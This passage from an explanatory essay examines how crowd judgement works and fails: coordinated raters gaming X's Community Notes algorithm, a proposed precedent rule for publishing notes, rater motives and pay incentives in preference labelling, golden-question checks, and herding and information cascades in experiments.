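Truong and colleagues next added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12 per cent of all raters did this every time, the algorithm displayed no helpful notes. Its filter for poor raters, which checks people's ratings against the verdicts, worked until about that point, when there were enough bad raters to influence the verdicts themselves. When the bad raters coordinated to mark down only one side's notes, they could hide all of that side's helpful notes by making up about 20 per cent of raters, while the other side's notes were hardly affected. If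 the honest raters were already polarised or selective, a share as low as 5 per cent could hide most of the targeted notes.

These thresholds depend on how the researchers built their simulated crowd. The bad raters could tell which notes were truly helpful, but real bad raters often can't. Many of the errors were small. Without bad raters, the displayed notes were on average about 1 per cent less helpful than the ones that should have been displayed. But when a quarter of the raters were bad and coordinated, the targeted notes that were displayed were 55 per cent less helpful.

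People try to influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note "not helpful". The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, had become public about three hours after somebody proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The timing is suspicious, though ordinary new ratings can have the same effect. Journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other channel. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work on Community Notes, reports that X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and has deployed further protections against faked agreement.

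### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed comparing a new note with notes that X has already displayed. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the viewpoint line: the strength of the support, the strength of the opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the middle. To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five or more displayed notes. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and must not do worse on every measure than a note X rejected. It must then pass all these tests again after the program adds one imaginary rating of maximum opposition.

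Under the present rule, a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's average and make the note lose its place. With the comparison in Laprevotte's rule, an extra supporting rating can never do this, as long as the raters' estimated positions stay fixed.

He tried the precedent rule on 857,256 notes written after early November 2025. X had displayed 91,670 of them. The rule chose 105,019, including three-quarters of those X had displayed and 35,945 that it had not. Randomly chosen users' ratings were 86 per cent "helpful" for these additions and 87 per cent for the notes that only X had displayed. When both systems chose a note, the precedent rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a modest gain against an average wait of 26 hours. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because some of X's decisions came very late.

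About a third of the additions that the rule would have displayed early no longer qualified by the time their status locked. The rule would also make it harder for hostile accounts to suppress a note but easier for them to promote one. The test used past data, so it could not show how people would have rated a note after seeing it displayed. X could limit the first problem by rechecking notes until they lock, as it does now. That would leave 22,351 additions, which randomly chosen users rated about as highly as the notes X displays overall.

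### What would work for preference labels

Leniency matters less when a rater must choose between two answers, because even a generous person has to pick one. It does matter for thumbs-up ratings, and for votes such as Arena's "both are bad", which became more common even though the models had not changed. A developer could use an estimate of each rater's leniency, like $i_u$, to help distinguish harsher voters from worse answers. The same approach could estimate other habits, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

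Viewpoints are more useful, and a developer could add them to the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing the score gap $r_A - r_B$ with $r_A - r_B + f_u(f_A - f_B)$. Suppose raters with $f_u = 1$ like long answers, raters with $f_u = -1$ like short ones, and A is the longer answer. If the shared gap in quality is 0.5 and $f_A - f_B$ is 2, then 92 per cent of the first group will choose A, but only 18 per cent of the second. If four out of five raters belong to the first group, A gets about 78 per cent of the votes. Fitting the ordinary formula to those votes would give a quality gap of 1.2, more than twice the real one.

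To estimate these positions, a developer has to know which labels came from the same person, and needs raters who labelled some of the same answers. Most preference datasets fall short on both. Half of the scored notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data had at least 37 ratings, but a pair of answers often has one label, and even in MultiPref it has only four. The developer would probably have to train a model to predict an answer's position from its text.

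It is also unclear whether everyone should get the answer both groups can accept. Recommendation systems use almost the same formula for the opposite purpose, to give people what suits their own side. That may be the better approach for a poem about a goldfish. Bridging makes more sense when one answer has to serve everybody, as with a chatbot's standard reply to a question about an election.

Random sampling would be the easiest part for AI developers to adopt, because it doesn't require estimating anybody's viewpoint. People who volunteer ratings by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down may differ from those who never do. A company could ask randomly chosen users about randomly chosen answers, and hold back a new model if those users liked it much less than the volunteers did.

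### When broad approval stands in for truth

The formula contains no term for whether a note is true. It relies on the idea that people who usually disagree are unlikely to approve the same falsehood, which is reasonable when their mistakes come from opposing loyalties. If both sides share a false belief, they can still agree on a note that repeats it.

Accurate notes can also stay hidden because people dispute them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 27 per cent of notes about scams, 9 per cent of those about COVID and vaccines, and under 7 per cent of those about immigration. Some of the contested notes were probably bad, but an accurate one would have had more trouble reaching the threshold than an equally accurate note about a fake giveaway. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines look more accurate.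 A hidden correction may therefore do some harm if readers take its absence as a sign that nobody objected.

A single line of viewpoints can miss a disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions of held-out ratings. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people on the first line, X had displayed 72 per cent of those that also caused little division on the second, but only 12 per cent of those that caused the most division there.

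A conservative and a progressive who both trust the health authorities may approve the same vaccine note, while a conservative and a progressive who distrust them both reject it. These ratings would show little political disagreement, and the present model would give the note a mediocre score. Adding the second line, for trust in the health authorities, would show where the support came from, but X would still have to decide how to use that information. Requiring agreement across both lines would hide more notes and accepting agreement across either would display more, but neither rule would establish whether the vaccine note was correct.

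## Why volunteers and paid raters contribute, and how it affects their work

The bridging algorithm can only weigh the ratings it receives, and nobody on Community Notes has to rate anything. People's motives affect whether they contribute, which items they judge, how much care they take and how long they stay. The same motive can help with one of these and harm another. Someone who joins to embarrass the other party's politicians may check sources carefully and come back every day, but never look at a false post from their own side. Dividing raters into caring volunteers and careless paid workers is therefore too simple.

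### Why people start

Some of the Haiti volunteers were looking for someone they knew. One woman's brother had arrived in the country two days before the earthquake to teach, and she joined Twitter about 12 hours after the earthquake to ask students from his school for news. Starbird and Palen found that four of the five volunteers with personal ties began by focusing on a single person or place and later helped with other people's needs.

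The rest had no such ties and mostly described a duty to help. One said she "could not sit back" and watch others do something. Another had little money and did not feel brave enough to travel to Haiti, but could help through Twitter. They gave these accounts months later and may have remembered their reasons as nobler than they were.

People also volunteer for far less urgent work. In Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project, they sort pictures of galaxies by shape. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2013) surveyed nearly 11,000 of these volunteers and found that their main motive was to contribute to scientific research.

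Much less is known about the motives of Community Notes contributors, who are anonymous and therefore hard to interview. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford tried to infer these motives from contributors' behaviour in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025, since updated with data to June 2026). Many contributors write notes arguing that a post needs no note. X never shows these notes to the public, so the people who write them must be addressing other contributors and cannot be motivated by the hope of reaching a large audience.

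Paid workers come for the money, but often for other reasons too. In earlier survey research on Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of American workers and 20 per cent of Indian workers said they did tasks because the tasks were fun. The site was a main source of income for 14 per cent of the Americans and 27 per cent of the Indians.

### Which items people choose

Politics influences which posts volunteers on Community Notes choose to check. Martel (2024) cites research finding that participants were more likely to flag posts from the other political side and to rate fact-checks by their own side as good. Some of this research comes from a 2022 study of Birdwatch by Martel, Jennifer Allen and David Rand.

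Contributors can be biased in choosing which posts to check and still check them accurately. In the Birdwatch study, professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the research took place, reports that at least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors on 86 per cent of the tweets. Martel called partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content". But agreement from a single fact-checker is a fairly lenient test, and a sample of flagged tweets can't be used to measure how many misleading tweets the contributors missed.

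Suppose Party A's supporters post 100 false claims, and so do Party B's. Party A has 80 volunteers and Party B has 20, and each volunteer writes an accurate note on a different false claim from the opposing side. Notes then appear on 80 of Party B's claims but only 20 of Party A's. A reader who counted the notes would conclude that Party B's side lies four times as often. The bridging algorithm cannot fix this, because it only scores notes that have already been written.

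A developer who assigns pairs of answers to paid raters avoids this problem, but the raters still choose which jobs to accept. Workers on Mechanical Turk use discussion forums to find the best-paying and most interesting tasks, so an unusually well-paid job can fill up with people who follow those forums. A developer who wants a balanced group of raters has to consider how they heard about the work as well as which pairs they receive.

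### Volunteers and paid workers look for planets

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) makes the most direct comparison of volunteers and paid workers. It used a task from Planet Hunters, a project whose volunteers look for planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured each star's brightness about every half hour. The brightness dips when a planet passes in front of the star, and volunteers draw a box around each dip they notice on a graph of the measurements. Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1 per cent, and Earth would dim it by only 0.01 per cent, so some dips are very hard to tell from noise.

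The researchers offered a version of this job on Mechanical Turk. They used 250 graphs with artificial dips and 750 with no known dips, so they could score every box. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per graph, per box or per minute. Pay did not depend on accuracy, though the researchers prevented the most obvious abuses. For example, workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph and could draw no more than eight boxes on it.

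| | Volunteers | Pay per graph | Pay per box | Pay per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Seconds per graph** | 50 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| **Boxes per graph** | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| **Share of boxes that marked a real dip** | 65.6% | 66.0% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| **Share of real dips found** | 51.8% | 45.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Volunteers found the largest share of dips, but workers paid per minute drew fewer false boxes. If volunteers were simply more careful, they should have done better than every paid group on both measures. The comparison also changed with the difficulty of the graph. Volunteers' boxes were right more often than those of workers paid per graph or per box on the hardest graphs, but less often than those of workers paid per graph or per minute on the easiest.

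Some of the volunteers were keen amateur astronomers who wrote their own analysis software, whereas the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The volunteers' advantage on hard graphs may therefore reflect knowledge rather than care. They also used a different interface that asked additional questions, which probably accounts for some of the 50 seconds they spent per graph.

The comparison among paid workers is stronger evidence because they were randomly assigned to different kinds of pay. Workers paid by the minute spent over 60 per cent longer on each graph than those paid by the graph. Workers paid by the box drew about 40 per cent more boxes than those paid by the minute, and more of their boxes were wrong, although both groups made $4.80 an hour. They were not necessarily cheating, since Mao and colleagues suggest that someone paid for each dip may sincerely see more of them on an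 ambiguous graph.

In an earlier trial, researchers set piece rates so that anyone working at the volunteers' pace would earn $4.80 an hour. The paid workers went much faster, averaging about $8 an hour when paid per graph and $11 when paid per box, and some made more than $30. A company that pays raters for each preference label gives them the same reason to hurry.

Paying raters more may not improve their work. Mao and colleagues cite two studies, by Mason and Watts (2009) and by Rogstadius and colleagues (2011), in which higher pay per task did not improve quality, although in the first study it led people to complete more tasks.

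### Telling people what the work is for

Paid workers may care more if they know that their work is useful. Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* by hiring 2,471 people in the United States and India on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Everyone received 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on, down to 2 cents.

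The researchers thanked one group and told them they were helping to identify tumour cells. They told another group nothing about the purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". They also gave no explanation to a discard group, and told them in advance that nobody would keep their labels.

| | Tumour explanation | No explanation | Labels discarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Completed at least one image** | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
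| **Completed five or more** | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| **Share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre** | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The tumour explanation persuaded more people to start and to continue. It had no clear effect on accuracy after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two countries. But accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when workers knew their labels would be thrown away.

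Workers who know their labels will be discarded have no reason to fear that somebody will check them, which is a simpler explanation for that drop than discouragement over pointless work. In a survey at the end, the discard group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the group that had received no explanation. But the survey reached only people who had finished, so those who found the work most pointless may have already left.

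*Research as Leisure* reports almost the reverse from a field experiment with volunteers on the world's largest crowd science platform. Some volunteers read about how they would contribute to the outcome of a task, and others read about the labour it required. Both messages reduced the number of people who took part but improved the quality of their contributions. The researchers think the messages helped people judge whether the task suited them.

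This difference could arise because the two groups had different alternatives. Mechanical Turk workers were already looking for a job, and the tumour explanation gave them another reason to accept this one. The science volunteers could do something else with their free time, and a clearer description may have put off those who would have done the work badly. The tasks and messages also differed, so this is only a guess. But developers should not assume that stressing the importance of votes will attract more volunteer raters.

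A long-standing worry is that payment displaces people's own interest in a task, so volunteers would become less careful once they were paid. Neither experiment tests this, because neither introduced pay to people who had been working for free. Chandler and Kapelner's results do show that a sense of purpose can still matter to paid workers. At least one Haiti volunteer would have welcomed a wage. Nine days after the earthquake, frustrated by seeing the same calls for help day after day, she asked on Twitter whether the aid agencies could "at least HIRE us".

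### What a bonus is worth to a rater

If pay per label encourages speed, a company can add a bonus for care. Suppose a rater receives 2 dollars if her work passes a check, and taking more care would raise her chance of passing from 60 to 90 per cent. Her expected bonus would rise from 1.20 to 1.80 dollars. If the extra care takes ten minutes, she gains 60 cents on average for that time. If she could earn a dollar in those ten minutes by labelling more pairs, she would make more money by hurrying and accepting the lower chance of a bonus.

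Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse contracts of this kind in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company sets the terms, and the rater then chooses how much effort to make. The company cannot see her effort and can only estimate it from a limited number of test questions. Adding more questions may not remove this problem, because the rater can adjust to them.

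In the table below, she needs 80 right answers out of 100 test questions to earn the 2 dollars. The last column shows her expected pay if the company instead paid 2 cents for each right answer.

| Chance of answering each test question correctly | Chance of passing | Expected bonus with the pass mark | Expected bonus per right answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 56% | 1.12 dollars | 1.60 dollars |
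| 85% | 93% | 1.87 dollars | 1.70 dollars |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.00 dollars | 1.80 dollars |
| 95% | almost 100% | 2.00 dollars | 1.90 dollars |

With the pass mark, improving from 80 to 85 per cent is worth 75 cents, but improving from 90 to 95 is worth less than a cent. A rater at 95 per cent can relax considerably without risking her bonus. More test questions let her relax further, because bad luck is then less likely to push her below the mark.

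Payment per right answer avoids this. Each improvement of five percentage points earns her another 10 cents, however good she already is. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare how far the company falls short, under each contract, of what it could achieve by observing effort directly. If their formulas held exactly, going from 100 to 400 test questions would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size with payment per right answer, but only to about 44 per cent with a pass mark. However, with payment per right answer, somebody who clicks at random on the test questions would still collect about a dollar, so the company would probably have to lower the basic pay.

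These models assume that raters weigh only money against effort. Some raters also worry about losing their pay altogether. *Ethics and Tactics*, an early account of work on Mechanical Turk, describes how a customer there could reject a finished task, refuse to pay, and keep the work. This gives raters a strong incentive to satisfy the customer. When they label preferences, it could also teach them to guess what the customer likes instead of recording what they think.

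### Test questions when opinions differ

A golden question is one that the company already knows the answer to and hides among the ordinary questions. For a picture of a cat, the answer is "cat". The two necklace answers in MultiPref would not work as a golden question, because any choice between them could be sincere.

Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend pairs in which one answer is so much better that almost everyone would agree. To find them, the company picks the pairs where a reward model's prediction is furthest from 50 per cent. Human experts can then remove bad questions. The researchers tested this use of a reward model on six datasets of human preferences. They looked at the tenth of pairs about which the model was most certain, and in most of the datasets its prediction matched the human label for more than 90 per cent of those pairs.

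A golden question should also look like an ordinary pair. Surveys often include an obvious check, such as "Please select the first option", which people can pass without paying attention to anything else. The researchers compared such checks with their own golden questions in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. They measured how much more accurate annotators who answered every test question correctly were on the other pairs than those who made at least one mistake. The gap was wider with the golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful raters, although this does not prove that they made anyone more careful.

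A golden question can detect a rater who isn't reading, but it is much less useful for measuring how carefully she weighs two good answers, which is where human judgement is most useful. She could read just long enough to rule out an obviously bad answer and guess the rest of the time. Using a reward model to choose the questions is also risky. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, perhaps because it favours the longer answer, a rater who notices the mistake will lose money unless an expert has removed the question.

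The company can check a rater's work without knowing which answer is better by showing her the same two answers again later and seeing whether she makes the same choice. Suppose one rater pays attention to 95 per cent of pairs and another to 80 per cent, and both toss a coin for the rest. When opinions are divided, the two would agree with an expert at almost the same rate. But if an attentive person repeats her earlier choice 95 per cent of the time, the first rater will repeat hers about 93 per cent of the time and the second about 86 per cent.

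Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many pairs an expert would need to inspect to judge one rater reliably. For three of the four real datasets they examined, the estimate was between 100 and 500 pairs, even on optimistic assumptions. They point out that a company that could afford this much checking could hire the experts as raters instead.

Their method is good at catching raters who guess at random, but it can miss those who are careless in a consistent way. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice every time a pair is repeated. A rater could also paste every pair into a chatbot and copy its verdict, so the company would be paying for judgements that weren't human. This rater might pass both kinds of test, since the chatbot would probably get the obvious cases right and usually repeat its choices.

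### Users who judge their own answers

Users who choose between two of a chatbot's answers know what they were asking for, and they are unpaid. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) examines how a company might use these choices. Users have no reason to choose carefully, and some probably click on whichever answer lets them get on with their work. The company also can't easily insert golden questions, which have known answers and are used to check raters, because the users write the questions.

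Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be stronger. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answers more often than the weaker one's, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about equally. If $\mu$ is the share of attentive choices that favour the stronger model, and $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

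$$P(\text{stronger model chosen}) = 0.5 + \eta(\mu - 0.5)$$

If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70 per cent of the time, then over 100 choices a fully attentive user will choose it 70 times on average, a half-attentive user 60 times, and a random clicker 50 times. That makes the three fairly easy to tell apart. Over only ten choices, about one random clicker in six will choose the stronger model at least seven times.

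The company also needs to know $\mu$, because a fully attentive user produces the same results when $\mu$ is 0.6 as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does when $\mu$ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate it. The program can then estimate each user's attentiveness and keep only the labels from attentive users. In their tests, this filtering improved the model trained on the data.

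The main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. But a poet may sincerely prefer the weaker model's poems even if most users prefer the stronger model's answers. The program would treat her as inattentive and discard her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account, which would help if the company could identify the poets. Otherwise, the program would discard labels from careful users with unusual tastes along with those from careless users.

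### Why people stop

Some Haiti volunteers worked 16 hours a day or more. One still had nightmares months later about the cries for help, and another doubted that she could do such "emotionally draining" work again. Others lost heart when large aid organisations took control of supplies and made it harder for informal groups to obtain them. The strong sense of duty that led people to volunteer may also have led them to work until they were exhausted.

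For some volunteers, the work had become part of who they were. One described herself in her Twitter profile as a "voluntweeter", a word members of the group had begun using about nine days after the earthquake. More than half of the people Starbird and Palen interviewed had kept volunteering on Twitter in crises, and the researchers think this public identity gave them a reason to continue.

Mao and colleagues asked their paid workers why they had stopped looking for planets. Many had been interrupted by phone calls or other commitments, or had reached the limit of one hour or 200 graphs. Very few mentioned an earnings target. A significant number stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work. One wrote, "I wasn't sure if I was doing a good job or not." Some feared that their work would be rejected, which would lower their approval rating and could exclude them from later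 jobs, while others seemed concerned about giving the researchers bad data. In both cases, the lack of feedback can drive away conscientious people, leaving more of the work to those who don't worry about quality.

People who stay longer can be less accurate. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower on images workers labelled after their first ten. The researchers suspect people who labelled a great many images were working too fast.

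Many Community Notes writers stop within a year. Among people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 per cent were still writing a year later. The share fell to 34 per cent for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31 per cent for those who started in the second. New writers replaced those who left, and the number active each month levelled off at around 40,000. But by then X had opened the programme worldwide, so it can no longer grow by adding countries.

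Writers may be leaving because so few people see their work. Only about a tenth of notes are ever published, and the share has generally been falling since May 2024. People who write good notes may also be more committed, so simply comparing published writers with unpublished ones would not show whether publication keeps people writing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. X's threshold is 0.40. Whether a note scores 0.42 or 0.38 depends largely on luck, so the writers of such notes should be similar, but the note scoring 0.42 is far more likely to have been published.

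The researchers looked at about 10,000 first notes with scores near the threshold. They left out those within 0.01 of it, partly because a published note can slip to 0.39 without X removing it. They also had to account for notes that were published and later removed. About 69 per cent of writers just below the threshold wrote another note. Publication appeared to raise this by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so publication might make no difference or might encourage writers strongly. A simpler analysis gave a rise of about 3 points, which could also have been due to chance.

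The test covers only the first note, so it doesn't show whether somebody who has written 50 hidden notes eventually gives up. A cruder test came in May 2025, when a fault briefly stopped X from displaying any notes. The number of contributors dropped to 57 per cent of its usual level, so many people carried on even though the public could not see their notes. Some of them may not have noticed the fault.

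X has since begun accepting notes written by AI. A handful of AI writers now produce most of the notes that raters find helpful, while people contribute far fewer published notes than at the peak. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could not establish whether X introduced the AI writers because volunteers were leaving, or whether competition from the AI writers will cause more volunteers to leave.

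## Herding among crisis users, volunteer raters and paid raters

People may change their judgements once they know what others think, whatever their reason for taking part. Crisis users and Community Notes contributors can often see other people's judgements. Paid raters usually can't, but they can still make the same mistakes as each other.

### Different ways to reach the same answer

A man who doubts a report that a bridge has collapsed may see hundreds of people repeating it and decide that they probably know something he doesn't. Or he may keep his doubts but repeat the story to fit in with his volunteer group, where everyone believes it. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, calls the first informational influence and the second normative influence, a distinction from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard. Deutsch and Gerard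 repeated an experiment by Solomon Asch in which people gave an obviously false answer after seeing everyone else disagree with them. Participants still conformed when they exchanged answers anonymously, but significantly less than when they could see each other.

Herding means changing one's judgement to follow the visible judgements of others. People can also agree without herding. If a hundred people watch the same mistaken news bulletin, they may all post the same false claim without reading each other's posts. Like herding, this produces correlated error, where many people are wrong about the same things. Hiding people's posts from one another would prevent herding, but not errors that come from a shared source.

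### How sensible people settle on a wrong answer

Herding can mislead a crowd even if nobody cares about fitting in and everyone reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a simple model of people adopting or rejecting a behaviour. The same mathematics applies to a rumour.

Suppose a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and people judge it one after another. Each person has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them.

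1. The first person follows her clue.
2. The second person can work out her clue from her verdict. If his own clue agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both have said "true". The first verdict makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of the rumour. The second is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin, and it raises the odds to about 3.1 to 1. If the third person's own clue points to "false", the odds fall only to 1.3 to 1, so she says "true" anyway.
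4. The fourth person knows that she would have said "true" whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was and also says "true", as does everyone after him.

In an informational cascade, people's verdicts no longer depend on their own clues, so the verdicts add nothing to what the crowd knows. If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

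After two people, the chance that a cascade has begun is 59.5 per cent for the right answer and 19.5 per cent for the wrong one. The other 21 per cent of the time, the process starts again with the next two people. By the tenth person, it has almost certainly produced a cascade. If each clue is right with probability $p$, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

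With $p$ at 0.7, this comes to 24.7 per cent, so the crowd is right about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than one person alone (70 per cent). If 101 people with the same quality of clue voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes. The people in the cascade have just as much information between them, but most of it is never shared.

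A later review by the same researchers and Omer Tamuz, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), explains that a crowd would eventually reach the right answer if people could see each other's clues. On Twitter, people share a clue when they reply with something like "I drove over that bridge ten minutes ago", but a plain retweet shows only their conclusion.

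The review also shows that letting the best-informed person speak first can be harmful. If her clue is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, everyone after her will follow her regardless of their own clues, and the crowd will be only as reliable as she is. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which would have reduced this problem.

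Cascades also break easily. After a thousand people have said "true", the evidence is no stronger than the first two verdicts. If someone then publishes one clue that points to "false" and is as reliable as each person's private clue, the next person will go back to using their own. This may be partly why a rumour that thousands have repeated can collapse after a denial, though an airline's statement about its own plane would be strong evidence with or without a cascade.

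The 25 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Twitter users get rumours wrong, because real users don't judge rumours one at a time in a fixed order, and few of them calculate odds. The model also allows only two verdicts. If people could state how likely they thought the rumour was to be true, each answer would usually reveal something about the clue behind it, so a cascade need not form.

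### How many opinions a crowd really has

Correlated error makes a crowd behave like a smaller one. If two raters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ raters are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Here $\rho$ is 0 if one person's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same ones. Averaging the ratings of $n$ independent people cuts the variance of the error to $1/n$ of one person's. With correlated errors, it falls only to $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, and the formula finds the number of independent raters who would do equally well.

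| Correlation between errors | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | 1,000 raters count as |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.1, a hundred raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of raters can be equivalent to more than ten. A developer would gain much more by finding raters who make different mistakes than by hiring another 900 like those it already has.

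The formula assumes that every pair of raters is equally correlated, which is seldom exactly true. In it, $\rho$ is the correlation between raters' errors, not their labels. Two careful raters who both answer a hundred factual questions correctly agree every time but share no errors. To measure $\rho$, a developer therefore needs questions with known answers, which are scarce when raters judge which poem they prefer.

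### Popular songs and upvoted comments

It is hard to prove from observation alone that people follow one another, because a popular item may simply be good. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that addressed this problem. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

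All the songs started with no downloads, so without social influence the eight worlds should have ended up much alike. But they differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few hits in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

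Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The increase may have come partly from people trying whatever was at the top of the page, rather than trusting earlier visitors' taste. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 new participants, inverted the songs' true popularity before displaying it. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

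In a comparable experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered the initial ratings of comments on a real news website where readers voted comments up or down. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. According to MIT News, a comment with an artificially raised rating was 32 per cent more likely than an untouched one to get a positive vote from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average.

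Lowering a rating had no such lasting effect. It attracted more negative votes, but even more people voted the comment back up. Duncan Watts, who worked on the song experiment, suggested that this might reflect a general habit of voting positively on that site. Readers herded on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

Altered ratings also attracted more votes, so the result might have come from a change in who voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers checked this by following the same users over time. They found little evidence that raised ratings drew in mainly positive voters, and concluded that some people had changed their opinions.

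We can't tell from either experiment whether the crowd became less accurate, because nobody can say which song or comment deserved to win. Researchers needed questions with right answers to measure accuracy.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times, earning money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two.

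The correct number of murders was 198. A few students guessed enormous numbers, which raised the average first guess to 838. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, 174, which gives such guesses less weight. When students saw one another's estimates, their answers became much more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly.

This is often taken as evidence that influence harms crowds, but the arithmetic is more favourable. For any set of estimates,

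$$\text{crowd's squared error} = \text{average individual squared error} - \text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose three volunteers guess that a shelter is holding 100, 200 and 300 people, and the truth is 230. Their average is 200, which is off by 30. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 180, 200 and 220. The average is still off by 30, but the typical guess is much closer to the truth. In general, if estimates become more alike while the crowd's error stays the same, individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. Becker reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this.

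The revised guesses could still mislead an outsider. The original range of 100 to 300 included the true number, but the new range of 180 to 220 does not. A relief agency that saw only the revised guesses might assume they were accurate because they were close together, and send too little food.

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then found conditions in which influence made the crowd as a whole more accurate. In their experiment, published in 2017 and described in Becker's dissertation, 1,360 people recruited online estimated things like the calories in a plate of food. Some worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of connections, and others in networks of the same size where one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. A control group answered alone. Everyone made three estimates, and people in the networks saw the average of their contacts'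 estimates before each revision.

In the 13 equal networks, the error of the average estimate fell by 10 per cent, that of the median by 12 per cent, and individuals' errors by 23 per cent. The crowd became more accurate even though its estimates became 43 per cent less spread out. The control group showed no significant change in the error of either its average or its median, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

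This probably happened because people who were closer to the truth changed their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people guess 110 and 160. If the first moves up to 120 and the second comes down to 130, their average falls from 135 to 125. The average wouldn't improve if the people with the worst information changed their answers the least.

In the centralised networks, the error of the average fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. A crisis account with a huge following may have a similar effect on its readers.

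Equal influence isn't always best. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two just described. Equal influence worked better when the first estimates were fairly evenly spread. Concentrated influence tended to work better when a few were wildly high, as with the estimates of Swiss murders. A few wild guesses can badly distort a simple average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them.

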